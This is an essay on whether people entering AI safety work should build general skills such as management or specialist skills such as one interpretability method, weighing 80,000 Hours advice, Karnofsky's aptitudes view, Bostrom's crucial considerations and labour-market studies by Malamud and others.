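# General or specialist skills when AI safety priorities may change

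## The choice between general and specialist skills

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The skills it requires take years to build, so people who want to work on it have to decide what to learn before they know which work will matter most when they finish training. A line of research may fail, or the power to decide how AI develops, which now lies largely with a few companies, may pass to governments.

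A 23-year-old with a good computer science degree might have two job offers. The first is from a small research group that works on a single method in interpretability, the branch of AI safety that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. She would spend two years learning to split a network's internal activity into pieces that people can label, and by the end few people would know the technique better. The second is from a growing organisation of thirty people, where she would run projects, hire staff, write for readers who are not engineers and build whatever software it needed. She would leave competent at many things but expert in none. She has to choose without knowing how the method will turn out. If it still looks promising in two years, the first offer was probably the better one for AI safety, but if it has failed, she may wish she had taken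 the second.

### Career capital

Either offer would add to her career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, reputation and savings that help a person achieve more later. *Career capital*, a topic page from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want to do good through their work, leaves reputation off the list. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) adds character, and calls savings "runway" because they let a person take a badly paid internship or spend some months retraining.

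The items on the list other than skills matter too. *The career and the community*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often owe their influence to networks and credentials as much as to skill. Its example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, where Jason Matheny and his team had excellent contacts and knew how American politics works. By the same reasoning, the graduate would leave a failed interpretability project with co-authors, some published work and a reference from a researcher whom other employers respect. Still, her two offers differ most in the skills she would gain, and most of the disagreement is about skills.

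### General and specialist skills

General skills, such as management, writing, software engineering and policy work, are useful across many roles and problems. Specialist skills have most of their value in one line of work, such as a single research agenda. Much of the writing on careers calls general skills "transferable" or "flexible" and specialist skills "narrow". 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of the organisation's 2026 career guide, contrasts management, which practically every organisation needs, with expertise in early Roman portraiture.

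Few skills are entirely general or entirely specialist, but the same chapter contains a rough test for placing the rest. It suggests that almost everyone should be able to agree that leadership, operations, policy and communications are worth learning, whereas its list of specialist skills depends on its authors' views about which problems are pressing and where AI is heading. So one can ask how much of the case for learning any skill would survive a change of mind about priorities. Nearly all of the case for learning management would survive, but perhaps very little of the case for learning the graduate's interpretability method.

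The test is harder to apply because a skill can be general in only one respect, for example when it is useful for many problems but only in one kind of institution. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), discussing the trade-off in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, give a great civil servant as one example of transferable career capital. Such a person can work on pandemics for three years, then on AI, then on energy, without changing employer. But much of what she knows is how a ministry drafts a rule and whose signature it needs, and that is worth much less outside government.

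An interpretability researcher is in nearly the opposite position. Her research question is narrow, but to pursue it she has to become a decent machine-learning engineer, and a great many employers want those. 80,000 Hours lists machine-learning engineering as a specialist skill but describes a range of uses for it. An engineer can implement other people's safety research, build AI tools that help governments make decisions, move into AI policy or communications with more credibility, or earn a large salary and give much of it away. Her feel for one interpretability method does not transfer in the same way. The graduate's first offer therefore involves both kinds of skill, and she would do well to ask how much of each. Two years of writing serious experimental code would teach her far more that she could use elsewhere than two years of interpreting the output of tools that someone else wrote.

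The civil servant's case is also mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, the next chapter of the guide, says that the usual routes into policy also build connections and professional skills that are useful outside it. But it says that working for a politician will associate the person with a single party, which narrows their options for reasons unrelated to skill.

According to 80,000 Hours, someone who has studied mathematics can move into economics, physics, biology or machine learning more easily than people in those fields can move into mathematics. The guide gives the example of Bilal Chughtai, a mathematics graduate who began a doctorate in cosmology and left after a week. He took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side, did a series of fellowships and ended up working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, all in less time than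 the doctorate would have taken. His route is evidence that people can move from general to specialist skills, but because career guides select success stories, it doesn't show how often such moves succeed.

General skills can also lose their value. 80,000 Hours warns people against training as writers or translators without thinking seriously about how AI will affect those jobs. It still lists communications as a transferable skill, but expects the value to shift from producing text to judging what is worth saying. The graduate's second offer involves a lot of writing, so it is risky even if AI safety priorities never change.

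### How a priority can be overturned

Priorities often change in small ways, and most of these changes would not trouble her. If a rival group found a better variant of her method, she could learn it in a month. The changes that bear on her choice are larger, and they come from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls crucial considerations. In his July 2014 talk at Oxford, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts if they took it into account.

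His first illustration is a walker in a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The walker is adjusting details, such as the exact bearing or how much water to pour away, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. The careful work on the bearing is now worthless, and refining it further won't help.

Bostrom's worry was that such discoveries may come in a series, each one reversing the last. He called this a deliberation ladder, and worked through one about whether to fund nanotechnology:

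1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Do not fund it, because it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway and it had better be somebody responsible.
4. Add no funds, because the responsible people are already ahead and more money only shortens the time left to prepare.
5. Fund it at once, because serious preparation will start only when a large project starts, and a project that starts early takes longer.
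6. Oppose it, because superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), if it came first, could remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not do the same for the danger from AI.
7. Do not oppose it openly, because that would alienate the very scientists whose help one needs.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ended there. A student who began a long training in nanotechnology at the first step would have had reason to change their mind about that choice several times before finishing.

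Bostrom did not think every kind of decision involves such ladders. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life, and their experience has settled many of the basic questions. He thought ladders were more likely for someone trying to do the most good on the largest scale, where nobody has had much feedback. Decisions about AI safety are closer to this second case, at least for people who choose the work for its effect on the long-term future. Bostrom's advice was tentative. He recommended avoiding hasty acts, especially irrevocable ones, and looking for missing considerations. He also recommended revising one's estimates by less than each new argument seems to justify, since another argument will probably follow. He suggested building capacity rather than pursuing very specific goals, but he meant civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, so this advice may not apply to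 one person's choice between general and specialist skills.

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that changes priorities. A reversal is a resulting change large enough that a well-informed person would switch work because of it. The graduate might face a reversal if someone proved that her method gives false explanations of large models. She might also face one if a new law moved the main decisions about advanced AI from companies to a ministry, because even if her method were sound, she would no longer work where those decisions are made.

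### Hedges and option value

The usual argument for general skills is that they protect a person if priorities change. It draws on two ideas that are easy to confuse, hedging and option value. A hedge helps you if your best guess is wrong but leaves you somewhat worse off if it is right. Option value is the extra value of a choice that lets you decide again after learning more. Fire insurance is a hedge without option value, because the insurer pays after a fire and the owner has nothing to decide. A refundable train ticket costs more than an ordinary one, but it has option value because the traveller can decide later whether to go.

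General skills mostly keep options open. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital* calls career capital that does this "flexible", and holds that it matters more the less certain a person is about her future career. 80,000 Hours once urged people who were unsure to build flexible career capital, but has since given that advice less weight, according to EA Forum's *Career capital*. Options are valuable only to someone who might use them, however. If a graduate would stay in a generalist job whatever she learned about AI safety, she has given something up for flexibility she will never use.

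### Time and position

How much she should give up also depends on how long she has. Timelines in this field are wide probability distributions over when AI will have transformative effects. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes three scenarios, ranging from artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

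The window is the number of years left in which a person's work can still affect the outcome. It depends on AI timelines but can differ from them, because the decisive choices might come well before AI transforms the economy, or some years after. Two years of training would take up two-fifths of the graduate's window if it is five years long, but only a tenth if it is twenty. After a reversal, she would also need retraining time, meaning the years it takes her to become productive in a new line of work. General skills may shorten that period but not eliminate it, since after two years of management she would still have to learn interpretability before she could work on it.

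Leverage is how much a person in a given position can change what happens with AI. (Bostrom uses the word for how much good an intervention does, and contrasts it with "sign", which is whether we want more or less of something.) Qureshi reports Todd's comparison of a fresh graduate with a senior government official. The official may be able to change a policy this year, so he has good reason to act as if time were short. The graduate can change little this year, whatever her timelines, so she can give more weight to scenarios in which she has time to use her training. Leverage also depends on where power lies, so people can lose leverage in a reversal even if their skills haven't changed.

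### Three kinds of uncertainty

People who say they want to keep their options open may be unsure which work will matter, what they will be good at, or what they will value. The last of these covers both the sort of organisation they could bear to work in and their view of what is worth doing. Chughtai seems to have had at least two of these doubts at once during his week as a cosmologist. He thought the research would make little difference to the problems he cared about, and he did not much want to be an academic.

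The doubts call for different remedies. A person can learn a lot about her own abilities and tastes fairly quickly. Koehler and colleagues recommend talking to someone who does the job or spending a summer in it, and the graduate could try a small interpretability project for a few weeks before accepting anything. But an internship won't show her whether governments will control AI in 2032. Some of that uncertainty will shrink only as events unfold, even if she knows her own mind perfectly. The argument about hedging in AI safety concerns this uncertainty about the future.

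The choice can also depend on personal fit, which is how well a person can expect to do in a kind of work compared with others who do it. The differences can be large. In the conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, Todd worried about readers who struggle through economics because 80,000 Hours favours it, when they could have been outstanding psychologists. If the graduate has a rare gift for interpretability and is a poor manager, she may be right to take the first offer even if she thinks a reversal is likely. If she would be about equally good at both jobs, fit won't help her choose, and she still has to judge what will matter.

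### Three positions

Todd said in 2020 that he was unsure which kind of career capital people should prefer in general, and the field has not settled the question since. One view is that people should build general skills first and specialise later, because nobody can yet say which work will matter. A second is that they should specialise now, because the problems are moving fast and the field needs trained specialists during the years people would spend building general skills as a hedge. A third is that each person should commit to one speciality, while the field hedges by covering specialities different enough that some will be useful however priorities change.

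## The case for general skills first

The argument for building general skills first and specialising later has four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably predict which work will matter over a whole career.
2. Specialist skills lose much of their value in a reversal.
3. General skills keep most of theirs.
4. Better information will come in time for people to use it.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a reason to put off specialist training, because waiting would let them make a better guess about priorities before committing years to it. The argument is much weaker if any one of the claims is false. For example, if priorities remain unpredictable, someone who waits five years will still be guessing, with less time left. And if specialists lose little when priorities reverse, there is little reason to hedge.

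### What the advocates recommend

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out his version of the advice in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), written for people who prioritise the long-run future. He suggested that they build an "aptitude", meaning skill in a broad kind of work that they could do for many causes and employers, rather than aim for a particular job on a particular problem. His list includes running organisations, rising through a bureaucracy, communicating ideas to a chosen audience, software engineering and research on open-ended questions.

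His main reason, which has little to do with hedging, is that he thinks people differ in how good they are at an aptitude far more than aptitudes differ in importance. He writes that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". An outstanding communicator will probably do more good than someone who can barely keep a job in a field that looks more important. So he tells people to pick the aptitude where the fewest others are more in demand than they are. He declined to rank the aptitudes by impact because any ranking would be a wild guess that could change quickly with the state of the world.

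Karnofsky favours depth in a portable aptitude over breadth for its own sake. He warned that "specialization is powerful" and advised against pursuing several aptitudes at once early in a career. He thinks people should start with one and add a second when they notice an opportunity, as when a good software engineer turns out to be good with people and starts to manage other engineers.

This complicates the choice between the graduate's two job offers. Her second offer, from the growing organisation of thirty people, is the sort of job Karnofsky particularly likes for beginners, because they can try many kinds of work and find out which suits them. He thinks performing well matters more at this stage than caring about the employer's mission. But if she left after two years competent at many things and expert in none, she would have done only the first half of what he recommends.

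In 2020, Benjamin Todd advised people who need both general and specialist career capital to get the general kind first. This order makes sense if a change in priorities would affect the value of specialist training most, because people would then choose their specialty last, when they know the most.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a different case in *The career and the community* (2019), arguing that most effective altruists should spend their first few years building career capital outside the movement's own organisations. Effective altruists try to find and do whatever helps others most. Ngo's reasons were partly about networks and credentials. In his view, a newcomer soon knows enough people in the movement to reach nearly everyone else in it through them, whereas each outside contact gives the whole movement access to someone new.

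Ngo also thought that people give up little by waiting. He guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that the same person might be more than ten times as valuable after some years of experience elsewhere. He called the first guess very uninformed and said he was very uncertain about the second. His argument is much weaker if early work is in fact worth a lot. If it is worth as little as he guessed, people should build career capital first even if priorities never change.

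Karnofsky's case is weakest for credentials that take years to earn. A commenter on his post, called Linch, reported that more than 60% of the longtermists he knew with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them. That is one person's impression of his friends, but Karnofsky replied that he too was sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone was confident of wanting a career that required one.

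### How far ahead anyone can plan

In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from August 2021, Karnofsky said that most people's best guess about where their career will be in ten years is wrong. He imagined two project managers. One is learning the trade to work for an effective altruist organisation, while the other has no plan and only wants to find out whether she is good at it. Twenty years later, those organisations have all the project managers they need, but an AI company needs a good manager for an odd job that didn't exist before. In his example, asking whether she was good at the work was more useful than planning for a particular kind of employer.

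The history of effective altruism gives some support to learning general skills first. According to *The career and the community*, the movement first told people that it was short of money, so many of them took well-paid jobs to donate. It then told them that it was short of talent, so recent graduates applied for jobs they couldn't get. By 2019, it was telling them that it lacked people with particular skills. Ngo also noted that politics had become a recommended career only in the last few years, and wondered what else the movement was overlooking.

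In the same year, one of 80,000 Hours' critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how anyone could build narrow career capital for the needs of five or ten years ahead, when the shortages by then would surely be different. The critic recalled that the organisation had strongly recommended management consulting and technology start-ups a few years earlier, and thought that a reader who had made sacrifices to follow that advice would now find that 80,000 Hours saw little value in it. 80,000 Hours had also changed its advice about career capital, favouring specialist skills in its annual review for 2017.

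A defender of the organisation answered that a plan can fall short of the best option and still be close to it. Someone who trains for AI policy work in government may find in ten years that the field is crowded, but they could move to a think tank or another area of technology policy and lose little. On this view, most changes in priorities are small and reversals are rare.

The reply is a good one for broad fields. Karnofsky seems to accept something like it, since he told 80,000 Hours that he was not very hopeful about finding a cause more important than the transition to advanced AI. He compared the search to drawing causes from an urn. If one of the first few may decide what sort of civilisation spreads through the galaxy, there is less reason to keep drawing. He thought the uncertainty lay within that cause, where people still lacked a clear idea of what they were trying to do and might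 discover considerations nobody had thought of.

So the premise looks strong for particular jobs, methods and shortages, and weaker for AI safety as a whole. Much of the evidence is also about changes in what advisers believed or in how many people were competing for the same jobs, which are not quite the same as changes in what would help. But the weaker case for the field as a whole offers the graduate limited comfort, because her first offer would tie her to a single method within a single branch, where prediction seems hardest.

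### What specialists lose when they switch

In *Breadth vs. Depth*, the economist Ofer Malamud (2010) studied how leaving the field they trained in affects graduates' wages. He used a survey of people who finished British university degrees in 1980, which was not specific to AI safety. Those whose first job was unrelated to their degree earned about 7% less in the first year than similar graduates who stayed in their field. Six years later, he found no significant difference between the two groups. His explanation was that people keep learning on the job and learn fastest when they know least, so those who switched caught up.

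This only partly supports the premise, because the wage loss was fairly small and temporary. But wages are a poor measure of how much AI safety would lose from a reversal. A bank may pay a former physicist well without using any of her physics, and six years is a long time to spend catching up if the window is only ten. The people who switched may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure. Malamud mentioned indecisiveness as one possibility, although he thought their recovery counted against it.

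Another objection starts from Ngo's assumption in *The career and the community* that the most important skills are fairly transferable. He wrote that leading one team is much like leading another, and that a doctorate matters more for teaching people how to do research in their field than for what they learn about its particular topic. He used this to argue that young people needn't start inside the movement, since they can learn the same skills elsewhere. But if a doctorate on an unrelated topic prepares someone for AI safety, then two years on a failed interpretability method should also prepare the graduate fairly well for the next method, and she needs a hedge less than the premise implies.

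She would certainly lose her detailed knowledge of the method and any standing she had gained as one of the few people who understood it. That could still be most of her advantage over other applicants.

### What generalists keep

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a manager who keeps projects on schedule at a technology company will still be able to do so at an AI company. A reader further along in their career wrote under Karnofsky's post that much of what people learn in their first years of work is similarly unrelated to the field they work in. They learn how to ask a colleague for help so that the colleague agrees, and how to find several ways to solve a problem that would have seemed hopeless three years earlier.

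But a skill can remain useful while the person who has it becomes easy to replace. One of the critics in the 2019 exchange described someone who spends five to ten years preparing to run operations for an effective altruist organisation, only to find far more applicants than jobs. Operations is a very general skill, so this person could find work at an ordinary business. They might still do less good than if they had followed a conventional career and donated more of their pay.

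A second difficulty is that the skills a person keeps may be worth little when they matter most. Linch and Karnofsky argued about this in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Linch expected that generally competent people who were willing to drop everything and take on hard work outside their speciality would have an advantage in "crunch time", a short period when the most important decisions have to be made. He pointed to early cryptocurrency traders, to amateurs whose pandemic forecasts had often beaten established experts', and to AI safety itself, where fairly junior people seemed to be doing a lot of the most important work.

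Karnofsky conceded that people can get to the top quickly in new and neglected fields, including AI safety as it stood in 2021, but he doubted that crunch time would reliably be like that. He thought generalists would find something useful to do, but that many of the best openings would go to people who had spent years preparing for them. He had in mind senior people in AI companies and government, people who could run large organisations or already had large audiences, and people with many years' experience with large AI models. Another commenter added that the successful cryptocurrency traders they knew of had been outstanding at some relevant skill before they started.

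Karnofsky's list includes both general skills, such as running a large organisation, and ones closer to a speciality, such as years of work with large models. Everyone on it has developed one skill to a high level, so the premise is most useful to someone who does the same with a general skill. This means the hedge takes longer than it first appears. Karnofsky says that getting good enough at an aptitude to be in professional demand usually takes a long time, and a graduate who spent ten years becoming an excellent manager might have few years left to specialise. If she stopped after two, she would keep everything she had learned, but it might not be enough to get her a job that mattered.

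### Whether waiting brings better information

In *The career and the community*, Ngo gave the example of a senior executive at the World Bank, who can affect what whole governments do. He wrote that nobody could sensibly tell a student to gamble a career on getting there, but that after a couple of years on that path the student should have a much clearer idea of whether they could make it and whether anything there is worth pursuing. Karnofsky similarly thinks that two or three years is enough to judge one's promise as a communicator fairly well, and that people who are an excellent fit for open-ended research should be able to show it within a year of full-time independent work.

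*Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009), a working paper later published in a journal, provides better evidence than these estimates that people learn something valuable by delaying specialisation. It compares England with Scotland. English students apply to study a particular subject while still at school and then take little else. Scottish students typically enter a broad faculty, study several subjects for two years and then choose one. The same government sets economic policy for both countries, and graduates move fairly freely between their labour markets, so the comparison comes close to an experiment in when to specialise.

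Malamud began with a model. A student takes *n* courses in each of *k* subjects, then spends the rest of her *N* courses on whichever subject seems to suit her best. Each course adds one unit of skill in its subject and gives her a noisy signal of how well she fits it. When she starts work, the value to her of a job in a given subject is

value = *a* × fit + *b* × skill

where *a* and *b* are the returns to fit and to skill. She can still switch to the other subject at this point, but she will lose the extra skill that she built up by specialising.

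His simulations have 21 courses and two subjects. Early specialisers try two courses in each subject and take the remaining 17 in one, so they finish with 19 courses in it and two in the other. Late specialisers try six in each and finish with 15 and six. An early specialiser who switches gives up 17 courses' worth of skill, while a late specialiser gives up nine. If skill matters most, late specialisers should switch more often because they have less to lose. Early specialisers should switch more often only if *a* is large enough relative to *b*, because more of them will have chosen the wrong subject and correcting the mistake will be worthwhile.

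To test this, Malamud sorted degree subjects and occupations into twelve broad groups and counted graduates as having switched if their job and degree fell in different groups. About 42% of the Scottish graduates had switched. In his preferred estimate, the English rate was about six percentage points higher. The raw gap was wider, between 10 and 20 points, partly because Scottish students tended to choose subjects that fewer people leave. Undecided English students might also go to Scotland to put off the choice, so he used where students had lived before university to predict where they would study.

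Two further comparisons support his reading. Welsh students specialise as early as English ones, and he found no difference in switching between them. He also found no difference between people who had taken graduate degrees in England and in Scotland, where the timing is the same. Scots don't seem to be less inclined to change their minds in general, since 18% of them changed subject during their degree, against 7% of English students. It seems that the Scottish students used their two years to find out what suited them, and that this was worth more to them than the extra training would have been.

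The benefit is harder to see in their pay. In *Breadth vs. Depth* Malamud found no significant difference in average earnings between the two systems, either in the first year or after six. He suggested, as one explanation, that English students who had chosen badly could repair much of the damage by switching. If so, committing early and correcting the mistake later paid about as well as waiting. However, Kelvin Seah of the National University of Singapore, in a paper on the breadth of university curricula, found that graduates of more specialised programmes earned no less at first but fell behind as they gained experience. He found no sign that this was because they changed jobs less readily, and thought that their earnings had probably grown more slowly within firms. Breadth may therefore have raised earnings in that case, but apparently not by making it easier to change jobs.

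None of this tests the premise the hedging argument depends on. Malamud's students were learning which fields suited them, whereas the graduate wants to know whether interpretability will still matter in 2032. Malamud did note that broad training should be more valuable when the labour market is volatile, which is nearer to her problem, but his model does not require volatility and he did not measure its effects.

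The two kinds of information also reach people in different ways. A student in Edinburgh could find out whether chemistry suited her only by taking chemistry, and in the model each course she takes to sample a subject leaves one fewer for her speciality. News about AI is available to specialists and generalists alike. If a government takes control of the leading AI companies, specialists will hear of it as soon as generalists do, so general training may leave a graduate freer to respond but won't make her better informed. Specialists may even learn some things sooner. Ngo listed quicker feedback among the advantages of starting inside the field, because people who are wrong about which skills matter will find out sooner there. Researchers who use an interpretability method every day are likely to be among the first to suspect that it is failing.

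The premise therefore has some support when the uncertainty is about personal fit, but very little when it is about priorities. A graduate who doesn't know what she is good at has a sound reason to try different kinds of work before she commits. If she already knows she is good at interpretability and is waiting only to see how AI develops, Malamud's results give her no reason to wait.

### Carrying on as before

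One reader returned to Karnofsky's post about six months after first reading it and said it had probably harmed them. They had concluded from it that they could more or less continue life as normal, with a slight emphasis on building some useful aptitude. They now thought this was a bad plan, and very unlikely to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe if many people adopted it. They argued that it would be better to work out what needs to happen in the world and then learn the skills for that. They also said people should be suspicious of career advice that, when taken seriously, recommends roughly what they were going to do anyway.

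The reader still thought the advice was probably right for many people, though not for exceptional people who could take larger risks. They also suspected that they were now investing too little in their own long-run career capital.

The complaint fairly describes how many people would use the advice, but Karnofsky asked for more. He described a person with high expected impact as developing "aptitudes that few can match" and being "truly prepared to switch jobs if the right opportunity comes up". The plan hedges against a change in priorities only for someone who becomes outstanding and then does switch. Suppose the graduate thinks she has an even chance of becoming an outstanding manager, and a one-in-three chance of leaving a good job if she could do more for AI safety elsewhere. If the two are independent, her hedge has about a one-in-six chance of being useful if priorities change.

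They may well not be independent, because the better she does, the more she will have to give up to switch. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that being ready to switch is "super hard", and described someone who is happy and comfortable when a strange organisation asks them to take a giant pay cut and perhaps move house. Most people in that position would probably find a reason to stay. Ngo had seen a related failure in people who keep building career capital and never use it for their original goals. He also took seriously the worry that people's values drift when their colleagues don't share them.

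On Karnofsky's account, a successful person who never moves can still donate, interest their friends in the cause and make its events better for newcomers. Money is also a decent hedge, because a donor can redirect it in an afternoon, whereas a worker needs years to retrain. But people can do all of this from any good career, so these benefits give the graduate no particular reason to prefer management to interpretability.

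If she takes the second offer as a hedge, she has to stay ready to leave as well as keep up her skills. Karnofsky suggested savings, deliberate psychological preparation and enough contact with the people already doing the work that she wouldn't be lost when she joined them. She could also decide in advance what news would make her leave, and set a date to check whether it has come.

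## The case for specialising now

80,000 Hours used to tell readers who were unsure about their careers to build flexible career capital. By the end of 2017, its staff thought many had taken this advice too far, and *Annual review December 2017* (2017) listed this among the year's mistakes. Some of the organisation's keenest readers were going into consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups, which the staff thought were rarely the best first jobs for people who wanted to work on its top problems. The staff blamed their career guide for overemphasising flexibility. They had also put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a published career ranking. They now thought most readers should go straight into one of the organisation's "priority paths", which included AI safety research, or perhaps to graduate school.

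The staff gave three reasons. Narrow career capital in a top problem area is usually more useful there than flexible career capital, so consulting looks best only for people who are very unsure what to aim for. People can also build good career capital in jobs that do a lot of good straight away. Finally, the staff thought the discount rate on talent was high in some priority paths, and rising, which means that a capable person today is worth much more than the same person arriving in a few years.

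Only the claim about narrow skills is directly about specialising. The other two are reasons to start work in AI safety soon, in any role. If the thirty-person organisation in the graduate's second offer works on AI safety, she could build career capital and do some good there too, without specialising. The claim about narrow skills also depends on knowing which problems matter most. 80,000 Hours has since narrowed its own work to focus on AI, and its staff call that decision a bet that might not pay off.

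The advice to consider graduate school was also hard to reconcile with a high discount rate. AI safety research was the largest focus of 80,000 Hours in 2017, and its advice had led more than 15 people to attend graduate school with the aim of doing that research. Partly for this reason, the staff estimated that only 40% of the people who had made large career changes were already having an impact, compared with 72% the year before. Many of those who had started to specialise would therefore contribute later than the people 80,000 Hours had advised in 2016.

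### What the talent surveys measured

80,000 Hours had evidence from two of its surveys that employers valued good staff highly. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports an August 2017 survey of 38 people, mostly leaders of effective altruist organisations. The survey asked how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a June 2018 survey that asked almost the same question, and the medians were $3 million and $450,000.

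These figures show how much employers valued people they had already found, vetted and trained. They don't show how fast that value falls if people arrive later. 80,000 Hours first asked about delay in the 2018 survey, six months after its review had called the discount rate high. It asked respondents to think of a recent good hire, and to choose a number of years, *X*, that would make them indifferent between that person arriving when they did and two equally able people arriving *X* years later. The annual discount rate *r* then follows from

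(1 + *r*)^*X* = 2

The median answer from 24 people was two years, which implies a discount rate of 41%. The 10th percentile was 12% and the 90th was 169%. The survey also implied a median rate of 16% on donations, so these leaders were much more impatient for people than for money.

A student who spent five years on a doctorate would have to become about 5.6 times as valuable to make up for the delay at 41% a year, or about 1.8 times as valuable at 12%. Ngo guessed that a new graduate might become more than ten times as valuable after some years of experience elsewhere. If he is right, waiting would be worthwhile even at the median rate, as long as the experience took less than about six and a half years.

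80,000 Hours warned readers not to change their plans much on the basis of these numbers. A few respondents said they had no use for a second person with the same skills, which would push the implied rate up. Others may have been thinking of a project that would fail unless they could hire someone immediately. An employer in that position would have an excellent reason to want help now, but a student can learn little from this about the value of her work to the whole field.

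80,000 Hours was telling readers to prefer narrow skills while the employers it surveyed were asking mostly for general ones. *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reports an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations, ten of which wanted generalist researchers. In the 2018 survey, respondents could choose up to six kinds of talent that their own organisations would need over the next five years. Twenty chose operations, 20 chose management and 19 chose generalist researchers, while 11 chose technical expertise in AI.

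### How the advice has changed since

Readers also misunderstood the surveys. According to *The career and the community*, some graduates became disillusioned with the movement when talk of a talent shortage didn't lead to jobs. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its survey results saying that it was more useful to talk about shortages of particular skills for particular problems. Todd later said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the movement was now short of management and organisational capacity as well as specialist skills.

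Readers could also easily exaggerate the organisation's emphasis on its priority paths. In early 2020, a staff member asked some highly engaged community members how much they thought the organisation valued AI careers compared with its other long-term priorities. Their answers were two to five times as high as the staff's own, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. The staff decided against a blunt correction because an earlier post on earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had spread a stronger message than they intended. A reader who learned only that flexibility was a mistake has probably also taken away too strong a message.

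80,000 Hours never gave up on career capital, and in 2024 it wrote that most young people should put it first, even those who work on urgent problems. With its May 2026 chapter on career capital, it seems to have moved some way back towards its old position. The chapter begins with Kate, who joined a non-profit straight from university, found that she couldn't advance far and went to work for companies for several years. She now thinks she would have done better to start at a company. 80,000 Hours adds that leaders of non-profits often recommend training elsewhere first.

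80,000 Hours says that many of the highest-impact jobs need deep expertise in something specific. It recommends specialised skills that other people will be slow to learn, because these gain the most value when demand jumps. Its example is electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, who earn 37% more than the national average. But it also prefers skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, and calls eight years of medical school a much riskier choice than it used to be.

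These two recommendations are hard to follow together, because most skills that one person can learn quickly can be learned quickly by others too. The guide's answer is to look for a speciality that suits one's unusual strengths, so its advice suits someone with a rare gift for interpretability better than someone who merely finds the subject interesting.

### Contributions that need depth

In some work, a person can contribute very little until they know a great deal. Suppose the graduate's research group publishes an explanation of how a large model decides when to refuse a request. A capable generalist could rerun the analysis, get the same result and conclude that the explanation was sound. Someone who had used the method every day for two years might know that it can find equally neat patterns in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. She would think to run that test,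 and might discover that the explanation was worthless. Ten people with a fifth of her knowledge each could easily miss the problem.

If many of the important contributions in AI safety are like this, general training delays when a person can make them, and a career generalist may never be able to. Karnofsky would agree with part of this, since he also wanted people to become outstanding at something, but he disagrees about what that should be. However, even great skill in running projects would not have led anyone to try the random network.

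It isn't clear how long people need to reach that kind of depth. 80,000 Hours once guessed that people in most fields are most productive between 40 and 50, which suggests that expertise builds for decades. But newcomers to a young field have less to catch up on. In AI governance (the study of how governments and others should respond to AI), 80,000 Hours says that few people have more than a couple of years' experience, so newcomers can reach the forefront fairly quickly. It also thinks that people working on AI risk know far more about software than about hardware. An engineer who already understands how companies make chips might therefore know something that hardly anyone else in the field does.

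Plenty of useful work needs breadth instead. People who build organisations need some knowledge of management, operations, marketing and what the organisation does, and an expert in only one of these may do the job badly. The guide also cites work by the economist David Deming, who found that jobs needing both technical and social skills had grown most. His evidence is about the wider labour market, where employers want different things than those in a small research field do. Still, according to the guide, there is a huge need for people who understand AI and can also work in policy or communications, and neither a pure specialist nor a pure generalist would fit that description.

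### What happened when mathematics sped up

Depth may be worth more when a field is changing quickly. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for this effect among theoretical mathematicians. Simply comparing fast and slow fields would be misleading, because different kinds of people may choose to work in them, so they used the collapse of the Soviet Union as something closer to an experiment. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West and were well ahead of it in some areas but not others. When the barriers fell, the frontier moved forward suddenly in the areas where they had been ahead, and much less in the rest. Western mathematicians could hardly have anticipated this when they chose their specialities.

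The researchers classed mathematicians as specialists or generalists by how widely their work ranged across mathematics, and compared how the two groups performed before and after the collapse. Generalists did best in fields where the pace of change was slower, because they could draw on ideas from several areas. Specialists gained the advantage where the pace had increased, because they knew enough to use the new results. Other mathematicians also sought out specialists as collaborators more in the fields that had sped up, and generalists more in the slower ones.

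Parts of AI safety are moving fast, and much of the news comes from outside the field, when companies release new models. An interpretability researcher who understands the existing methods well should be among the first to see which of them will work on a new model. To that extent, the mathematicians' experience supports taking the first offer.

But the generalists in this study worked in several areas of pure mathematics, and most employers would consider all of them specialists. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be comparing a researcher who works on several technical agendas with one who works on a single method. The study does not compare either kind of researcher with someone who runs projects and hires staff, so the graduate can learn little from it about her second offer.

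Specialists are well placed when a field advances quickly by building on their knowledge, but they may be badly placed when rapid change makes that knowledge irrelevant. The Soviet results added to what specialists already knew, and proven theorems remain valid. In AI safety, a new kind of model can make an old method irrelevant. The collapse of the Soviet Union is therefore evidence only about how specialists fare when new work builds on their knowledge, and the graduate has more reason to worry about change that makes knowledge obsolete.

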